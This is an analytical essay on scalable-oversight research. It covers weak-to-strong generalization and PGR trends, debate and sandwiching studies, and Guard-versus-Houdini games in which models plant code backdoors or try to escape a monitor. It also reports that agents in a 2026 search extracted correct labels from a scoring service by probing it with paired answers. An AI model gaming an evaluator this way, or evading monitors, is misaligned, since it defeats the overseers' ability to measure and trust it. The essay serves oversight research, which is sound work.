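PGR gives every test question the same weight. Suppose one program in a hundred is dangerous, a supervisor judges 95% of programs correctly, and the ceiling model judges 99.5% correctly. A student that approves every program is right 99% of the time and has a PGR of 0.89, but it misses every dangerous program. Burns and colleagues balanced the two classes in their language tasks, which would expose this student. Balancing doesn't help, however, when one kind of danger is rare within its class. If one dangerous program in a thousand hides its flaw in an unusual way, a student that misses all of these loses only about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on a balanced test.

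*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) addresses one form of the problem, in which some groups of examples are scarce in the data. In one of its benchmarks, Waterbirds, the background of a picture usually matches the type of bird, so a model that relies on the background does well on average but badly on waterbirds shown on land. The paper derives the errors of supervisor and student in a mathematical model with such imbalances and reports experiments with ten pairs of models. As a remedy, it proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. This could help with a known kind of imbalance, but there would be no benchmark for a rare failure that nobody has thought of.

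Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured the share of the student's errors that are most dangerous, those where the student is confidently wrong while the supervisor is close to undecided. They tested four combinations of training methods on two datasets of human preferences, with supervisor and student each trained by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The share correlated most strongly with the variance of the student's scores. The covariance between the student's and supervisor's scores was also informative, but less so.

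Osooli and colleagues propose the variance as an early warning. Some of the correlation is expected, because a student whose scores all stay near one half can't be confidently wrong. The paper's confidence score also measures the probability of the reply people preferred, so as defined it requires a human label for each question. For questions that people can't judge, an overseer would need a version that works without labels.

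They also prove a limit on the student's error that makes fewer assumptions than the misfit theorem. Write R for the supervisor's average squared error and M for the average squared disagreement between student and supervisor. The student's error is then at most

(√R + √M)²

In the earlier example, where the supervisor's error is 0.4 and the disagreement is 0.24, the misfit theorem limits the student's error to 0.16. This formula allows an error of up to about 1.26. The misfit theorem gives a tighter bound because it makes stronger assumptions. Without them, a student with the same disagreement could be much better or much worse than its supervisor.

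Rare errors matter even more once developers train another model against the student's judgments. Suppose a reward model is 99.9% accurate but gives a very high score to the one reply in a thousand that it gets badly wrong. A person who reads 100 random replies has about a 10% chance of seeing one of these. A training process that tries 1,000 replies and keeps the highest-scoring has a 63% chance of finding one, and with 5,000 replies the chance is over 99%. Real optimisation would probably find such replies faster, because it doesn't sample at random.

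Burns and colleagues listed this as an open problem. They proposed training a reward model on weak labels until it has a high PGR, then checking whether reinforcement learning against it produces a better assistant. If the elicited ability isn't robust enough for this, they suggest that people could consult the strong model by hand as an "oracle", for example to ask whether a piece of code is safe to run. Mistakes matter less in an oracle than in a reward model, because nothing searches systematically for the questions an oracle gets wrong. Burns and colleagues write of the reliability that superhuman models would require, "We will not get this from strong benchmark performance alone."

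### People as the weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues proposed testing how well small models stand in for human supervisors by having children of about eight or nine label data for the strongest available models. If the results were similar to those with small models, the differences between small models and people would matter less. No such experiment appears to have been published, although a small one could easily have been missed. The closest is Bowman and colleagues' study of people helped by a chat assistant, but they did not train a model on the people's answers, so there is no student model whose PGR could be measured.

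Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Non-specialists could label several thousand medical or legal exam questions with known answers. The researchers would choose a small model that is as accurate as the non-specialists on those questions, train identical students on the two sets of labels, and compare the PGRs. Because both sets would be equally accurate, any difference in PGR would come from which labels are wrong.

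It isn't obvious whether a student would do better with labels from people or from a small model. People make different mistakes, so if each question goes to a different person, many of the errors should look random to the student and average out. Misconceptions that most people share would not average out, and a student might learn them faster than it learns a small model's errors, because they are the errors that a model trained on human writing can best predict.

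Guo and Yang's methods require a supervisor that is at least somewhat reliable, and they argue that human labels are unlikely to be entirely wrong or meaningless. But the methods also ask the supervisor the same question several times and give less weight to uncertain answers. With people, this takes time and money, and a rater who is biased in the same direction every time would look reliable. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their techniques don't yet account for raters' biases and differences in expertise.

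People also choose what to label, and would probably start with questions that look easy to them. Burns and colleagues ran a preliminary test of how this affects the results. Most datasets don't record how hard people find each question, so the team had GPT-4 judge which question was easier in many pairs and turned its judgments into difficulty ratings. Where human ratings existed, GPT-4's matched them better for mathematics than for some of the language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for small models.

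Burns and colleagues then trained models on correct labels for only the easiest 30% or 50% of questions and tested them on the harder ones. The models generalized very well, and accuracy rose more steeply with model size than in the main experiments. They warn that errors in the difficulty ratings may explain part of this, since some questions rated easy may have been hard. In chess, by contrast, training on easy puzzles did not improve play on the hardest ones.

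EleutherAI writes that weak-to-strong generalization "is not itself a complete solution to scalable oversight". Experiments with human supervisors would not change that, since someone would still have to check the result.

### The assumptions behind the plan

Burns and colleagues do not aim to align arbitrarily powerful systems with weak labels. They want to align the first model that can automate alignment research, and then have it work on the problem for its more powerful successors. They expect this first model to be superhuman in some important ways already. Besides the differences they discuss in their main text, they list six assumptions and say the list is incomplete:

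- Pretrained base models do not have long-term goals and are not deceptively aligned.
- Whatever people elicit from the model either withstands optimisation or needs to withstand only a little.
- The superhuman model has a natural concept, such as honesty, that people would endorse if they understood everything the model does, and that would be enough for alignment.
- Progress is gradual enough that somewhat superhuman models exist for a while before superintelligence, and people have time to use them.
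- Moderately superhuman models are enough to solve the rest of the problem, so that weak supervision might have to bridge a gap of at most about four orders of magnitude in effective compute.
- Developers can avoid catastrophe without first settling philosophical questions about human values.

They do not think these assumptions necessarily hold by default, and want researchers to test them or make them true. Several could fail at once. If progress were very fast, for example, the first model able to do alignment research might be far more than moderately superhuman, and developers would have less time to find out whether their reward models withstand optimisation.

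Four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, is the easiest figure to compare with experiments. It matches Jan Leike's rough guess about how far refined versions of current techniques might reach. The original experiments covered gaps of this size, with poor results on chess, but later studies mostly used smaller gaps. If compute grows with the square of model size, as EleutherAI estimates, EleutherAI's two models were about 2.4 orders of magnitude apart and the two in the April 2026 search about 1.8. The agents' best scores are therefore weak evidence about a gap as large as the plan allows.

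Effective compute may also be the wrong measure of the gap between a person and a model, since a person has no pretraining compute. A model can be much better than people at recalling facts and worse at other tasks, so a single number for the gap would average over very different cases.

Burns and colleagues suggested that another way to judge whether this kind of research is on track is to see if it becomes useful with existing models, for example by training GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision. If the findings were never useful, they wrote, this would be evidence that the research had taken the wrong direction. They also warned against optimising for present usefulness in ways that make the experiments less like the future problem. The inconclusive trial on Claude Sonnet 4 in April 2026 is only weak evidence that the research is off track, since it tested one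 method on one dataset.

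## What trend would separate oversight that scales from oversight that breaks

A single PGR from one pair of models won't settle an argument about future oversight, because a score of 0.5, for example, is compatible both with supervision that keeps working and with supervision that fails at the next model size. A trend might settle more, provided that people who disagree about oversight expect different trends. But "the trend in PGR" can refer to several different trends, which can move in opposite directions.

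### Which models change and which stay fixed

A researcher can keep one supervisor and train larger and larger students on its labels. This fixed-supervisor trend is the closest match to people supervising ever more capable models. Each coloured line in Burns and colleagues' graphs follows one supervisor in this way.

A researcher can also enlarge both models while keeping the ratio of their sizes the same. This fixed-gap trend matters for bootstrapping, where each model supervises the next.

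The following invented scores show how the two can diverge. Sizes are pretraining compute relative to the smallest model.

| Supervisor size | Student of size 10 | Student of size 100 | Student of size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 100 | | | 0.60 |

Along the top row, the supervisor stays the same and PGR falls from 0.40 to 0.05 as the student's compute grows. Along the diagonal, every student has ten times its supervisor's compute, and PGR rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The diagonal is encouraging for a chain of models in which each supervises the next, but the top row is discouraging for anyone in the position of the smallest supervisor. The 2023 chess results roughly followed this pattern.

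The easiest trend to follow is the best published score. On a given task this record can never fall, so it cannot show that supervision has stopped working. It also rises when researchers search harder or allow more methods, even if the models stay the same, so the jump from about 10% on reward modelling in 2023 to 0.97 on chat preferences in April 2026 belongs to neither of the other two trends.

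### A rising score with a growing shortfall

Even the fixed-supervisor trend can mislead, because PGR is a share of a gap that usually widens as students grow. The part of the gap that supervision leaves unrecovered, in percentage points, is

shortfall = ceiling − student = (1 − PGR) × gap

PGR can rise even as weak supervision leaves more of a model's ability unused. In an invented example, a supervisor is 60% accurate. A small student with a ceiling of 70% and a PGR of 0.5 reaches 65%, which is 5 points short of its ceiling. A larger student with a ceiling of 80% and a PGR of 0.6 reaches 72%, which is 8 points short. The larger student is more accurate, but it makes 40% more errors than its ceiling model (28 per 100 questions instead of 20), while the small student makes 17% more (35 instead of 30).

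The 72% is useful for choosing the best available code reviewer, but the 8-point shortfall is more relevant to whether models' abilities are outgrowing what developers can direct. For the shortfall to stay constant, the unrecovered share must halve whenever the gap doubles, so PGR would have had to rise from 0.5 to 0.75 to keep the shortfall at 5 points.

In the language-task results of Burns and colleagues, PGR rose with student size, and the median with the smallest supervisor ended at about 25%. Even if that median had started at zero, any increase of more than a third in the performance gap would have increased the shortfall. The confidence loss raised this PGR to nearly 80%, which removed almost three-quarters of the shortfall.

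On chess, PGR fell while the ceiling rose, so both factors increased the shortfall. With the smallest supervisors, the student matched almost none of the ceiling's gain.

Reward modelling looks stable by comparison, with a PGR near 10% whatever the student's size. A constant PGR means the shortfall grows in proportion to the gap. The gap was only a few points, so the shortfall was small too, but a few points of accuracy in predicting people's preferences may matter more than a few points on a quiz.

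A test can also be too easy to show a growing shortfall. Once the ceiling is close to 100%, the gap stops widening for a fixed supervisor, and larger students can only move closer to the ceiling. An upturn in the trend at that point is due more to the test than to supervision. The questions therefore have to be hard enough that the largest ceiling model still gets many wrong.

### What each side should expect

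People who expect oversight to fail have different reasons, and whether PGR is worth watching depends on the reason.

If the danger is imitation, models will copy more of their supervisors' mistakes as they get better at predicting what their supervisors will say, and the fixed-supervisor trend will turn down. Student-supervisor agreement on the questions that the supervisor gets wrong should start rising at the same time, or earlier. In the 2023 experiments this agreement fell, which fits the optimistic view. But those students may have found a small model harder to imitate than future models will find a person. If so, ordinary experiments will keep producing good scores until someone runs them with supervisors that the student can predict well. The trend is informative about imitation only in experiments of that kind.

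Others expect oversight to fail because superhuman skills will come from reinforcement learning or raw data instead of human text. They should predict high scores on tasks that resemble the pretraining data and low scores on skills the model acquired in other ways. The useful trend for them is the difference in scores between the two kinds of task, which an average over both would hide.

Deception is much harder to detect from this trend, because a deceptive model would behave well on tasks that can be checked. People who expect deception should therefore predict the same curve as people who expect oversight to work.

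Someone who thinks either imitation or deception could break oversight can work out how much a PGR trend should change their view. To use invented numbers, the probability that scores stay high in the next generation of students might be 90% if oversight will keep working, 90% if deception will break it, and 30% if imitation will break it.

| What will happen | Belief beforehand | Belief if scores stay high | Belief if scores fall |
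|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight keeps working | 50% | 62.5% | 18% |
| Imitation breaks it | 30% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Deception breaks it | 20% | 25% | 7% |

A fall cuts confidence in oversight from 50% to 18%, whereas a good result raises it only to 62.5%. The good result also makes deception more likely, because it rules out some of the competing explanations. More good results would keep shrinking the middle row, but the other two rows would stay in a ratio of five to two, so this person should never become more than about 71% confident that oversight will keep working.

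An opponent could dispute the 90% for deception because a model might give itself away on tests before it became good at hiding, in which case high scores would be some evidence against deception. That is possible, but it applies to models that are capable enough to mislead and not yet able to do it consistently. Tests designed to catch such models would detect deception better than a score averaged over ordinary questions.

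### Above human level, nobody can measure the ceiling

All of this assumes that someone can compute PGR. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate performance on tasks that need scalable oversight. Every measured trend in PGR therefore stops at or below the level of the best human experts, and the trend beyond that level, which matters most, has to be extrapolated. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether scaling laws could reliably extrapolate generalization error across many orders of magnitude.

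One way round the missing ceiling is to predict the result without labels. The measure that Xue and colleagues built from the models' internal representations estimates how far the student's predictions differ from the ceiling model's. They argue that this difference approximates the student's error if the ceiling model would be almost perfect, which they consider plausible for a superhuman model. In their theory, with squared errors, the general relation is

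√(student's error) ≤ √(difference) + √(ceiling model's error)

If the difference is 0.04 and the ceiling model's error is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.09. Above human level, researchers have to assume the ceiling model's error. The measure is also hard to use as a trend, because Xue and colleagues did not test whether it tracks the effect of making the student larger. It also requires the supervisor's activations on every question, which researchers can't read from a human in this way.

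Another measure that needs no correct answers is a model's persuasiveness, meaning how often a judge sides with it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) rated models this way using questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word). Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could not read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

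Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues needed the correct answers to find out whether a higher persuasiveness rating went with better or worse supervision in each procedure. A label-free measure like this rating can extend a trend whose direction someone has already checked, but it can't establish the direction on a new kind of task.

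Answers that arrive later are a more solid substitute. Biologists could guess which of several thousand designed proteins will bind to a target, months before a laboratory tests them. Experimenters would save a copy of the student model, then train the student on the biologists' guesses. When the laboratory results came in, they would train the saved copy on them to get the ceiling, because a newer model's pretraining data might include the results. The resulting PGR would cover questions that no person could answer when the labels were made.

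Because of the delay, each point on the curve takes months, and some outcomes depend partly on chance, which lowers the ceiling. The bigger limitation is that some questions never get an answer. An experiment can show whether a protein binds, but a program with a hidden flaw stays on record as safe if nobody finds the flaw.

Experts can also stand in for correct answers while they are still more capable than the people they check. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement, called "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts try to match a group of experts by using a model whose ability lies between the two groups. Both Kenton and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues simplified it by using known answers in place of the experts.

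The results from Khan and colleagues fit this pattern, and one can compute something like a PGR from their published accuracies. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 48% of the time without help, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate therefore recovered 62% of the gap between the judge's accuracy without help and with the story. Consultancy, which brought the judge to 54%, recovered about 13%. These ratios describe the judge's own answers, since no student was trained on them.

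Human judges were 60% accurate unaided and 88% accurate with debate. The study did not measure the accuracy of informed people. It took 89% from an earlier study as a lower bound, since it kept only questions that every reader in the earlier study had answered correctly when given unlimited time. Debate recovered 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%. Expert ceilings are usually somewhat uncertain, and in a trend this uncertainty could easily be larger than the change from one year to the next.

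Once models surpass the experts, the expert ceiling is no longer the most the strong model can do. A student that matched the experts would have a performance gap recovered of 1 even if it could have done far better.

### What other measures of oversight add

PGR measures what a strong model learns from imperfect supervision, while most other experiments measure how good the supervision is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) connects the two by noting that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one. An oversight procedure needs both good supervision and a strong model that learns from it, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

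Kenton and colleagues tested the judging step on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the debater was mostly Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. Compared with a judge answering the question alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks without this advantage, judges moderately weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate, and the weakest judge did better alone.

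Their most relevant result for oversight comes from a version in which the model chooses which answer to defend. The strong model chose the correct answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the task type. In consultancy, the judge tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent arguing the other side, judges did slightly worse when the model was right and much better when it was wrong. Training on the consultancy verdicts would therefore tend to reinforce the model's existing mistakes. PGR doesn't capture this because, in the experiments that measure it, the supervisor labels the questions before the student says anything, so the student can't persuade it.

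Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. But the effect was much weaker than in the study by Khan and colleagues, and it mostly disappeared on tasks where judge and debaters saw the same information. In both studies the main judge was as capable a model as the strongest debater, so neither trend is strong evidence about a judge far less capable than the debaters. The models also had not been trained to win debates.

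Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the capability gap itself the variable. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each model gets one rating for playing each role, on the Elo scale from chess, and the chance that the Guard wins is

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

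where H and G are the Houdini's and the Guard's ratings. The researchers then plotted these ratings against a measure of general ability, the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. They assume that skill at a game is flat below some minimum ability, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once a model plays as well as possible.

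"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tests oversight in four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden opponent through discussion. In Debate, a judge has to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

Whether oversight gets better or worse can depend on which models improve. In Mafia, both roles improved with general ability, and the Guards improved faster. Suppose, to use invented slopes, that a Guard's rating rises by 1 point per point of general ability and a Houdini's by 0.6, and that they start with equal ratings. If the Houdini gains 400 points of ability and the Guard stays fixed, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%. If both gain 400 points, so that the ability gap between them stays fixed, it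 rises to 72%.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved more steeply than the Guards, which is the worrying pattern. But the gap arose because more capable models were better at producing a backdoor that worked at all. They were no better at getting a working backdoor past the Guard. In Debate, stronger debaters gained no rating against the judge, but Engels and colleagues point out that this follows from the set-up, since the debaters oppose each other.

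The levels matter as much as the slopes. At a 400-point difference in general ability, "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates success rates of 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate, with lower rates for overseeing stronger systems. The Debate rate is the highest, but it is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random.

These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps in nested oversight, which uses a chain of models like the one in bootstrapping. With slopes of 1 for both roles, a general gap *g*, and an initial rating disadvantage *D* for the Guard, the Houdini's advantage at each of *n* steps is

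D − g + g/n

and every step has to succeed. For *g* = 500 and *D* = 300, an example that Engels and colleagues plot, a single step succeeds 15% of the time. Two steps succeed 43% of the time each, or 18% together. Three succeed 55% of the time each, but only 16% together. Two steps are best, and they still fail more than four times in five.

Under PGR, a weak bootstrapping step recovers less of the gap, but a later step can still recover more. In the oversight games, one failure ends the attempt. PGR fits better if the worry is that supervision leaves models less useful and less honest than they could be, and the games fit better if the worry is a single escape. Engels and colleagues add that repeated risks accumulate. If each round of nested oversight fails 10% of the time, the chance of having kept control halves about every 6.6 rounds.

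This approach addresses the case in which PGR is least informative, because the Houdini is trying to defeat the supervision. But the Houdini tries because a prompt tells it to. A model's ability to play an escaping AI in a story doesn't show that it would attempt a real escape or succeed at one, and a model with its own reasons to mislead might play the game badly on purpose.

Some newer work aims to prove guarantees rather than measure trends. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods that make an agent act cautiously with statistical techniques for limiting error rates, to give formal guarantees while the agent carries out a sequence of actions. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of when recursive debate stays reliable against obfuscated arguments, in which a debater hides a flaw that its opponent can't pinpoint. A guarantee would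 be more useful than an extrapolated trend, as long as its assumptions hold for the system in question.

### A forecasting question that could be settled

The 2023 prediction that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models has no date or threshold, so no experiment on present models could prove it wrong. A forecast that uses PGR has to fix the conditions first. One possible question reads as follows:

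> By 31 December 2027, will a single training method give the largest student a performance gap recovered (PGR) of at least 0.7 on all three tasks, with an average shortfall no more than two percentage points larger than the smaller student's?

The terms that define this trend are listed below, next to the conditions of the April 2026 search by Wen and colleagues. The compute gaps again use EleutherAI's estimate from model size.

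| Term | Draft question | April 2026 search |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters |
| Students | Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 72 billion parameters | Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters |
| Compute gap | 2.3 and 4.3 orders of magnitude | 1.8 orders of magnitude |
| Tasks | Judging mathematical solutions, programs and answers to professional exams | Chat preferences for the search, then mathematics and code |
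| Test data | 5,000 new, private questions per task, with a gap of at least 15 points | Existing public datasets |
| Methods | Training on weak labels, unlabelled questions and the student's own outputs | Any way of drawing out the student's ability |
| Submissions | One per method, with no scores until entries close | Unlimited, with a score each time |

The two students come from one family of open models, so they differ mainly in size. The larger one has a compute gap slightly above the four orders of magnitude in the plan of Burns and colleagues. The question includes a condition on the shortfall because the same PGR of 0.7 can leave more unrecovered at a wide gap than at a narrow one. An independent organiser would train every model. Before entries opened, the organiser would set each ceiling as the best of several runs on correct labels. With 5,000 questions and a 15-point gap, sampling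 error in a PGR of 0.7 would be about 0.05. The question omits preference data because it rarely offers a gap that wide, and this omission is a real loss.

The submission rule is strict because some agents in the April search extracted correct labels from the scoring service. They found the five test questions their model was least certain about, submitted both possible answers to each while keeping everything else the same, and checked which gave the higher PGR. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 10-point gap, one changed answer moves PGR by 0.01, which is easy to see. Sealed scores prevent this and also stop agents from choosing lucky random seeds.

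The organiser would also rerun each winning method with the weak labels shuffled at random, and count the method only if its PGR dropped by at least 0.2. This excludes methods that ignore the supervisor, including some that might be useful for other purposes. Before any method ran, the organiser would train every student and ceiling model to predict 100,000 of the supervisor's answers on unrelated subjects. This is a crude substitute for training on a great deal of human writing, but without it, people who worry that students will imitate their supervisor would have no reason to expect a low score.

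The question would be void if fewer than ten methods entered, since a "no" would then show only that few people had tried. Forecasters should also give two probabilities of "yes", one assuming that oversight will keep working and one assuming that imitation will break it. If the two numbers are close, the question needs redesigning before anyone spends money on it.

A looser version of the question shows why these terms are needed. Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 whether anyone would report a PGR above 0.9 by the end of the year. The agents' score of 0.97 would have resolved it "yes" in April, although it came from one narrow gap, one dataset and unlimited submissions. The question would have been poor even without that score, because Shi and colleagues had already reported 121% in 2025, and the 1,537.5% in the paper by Le and colleagues would also have counted.

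The April result would not have been enough under the draft terms. The chat score would not count, since the agents had optimised against that test. The best method's 0.47 on code is well below 0.7. The search also did not include a larger student, so there was no shortfall to compare.
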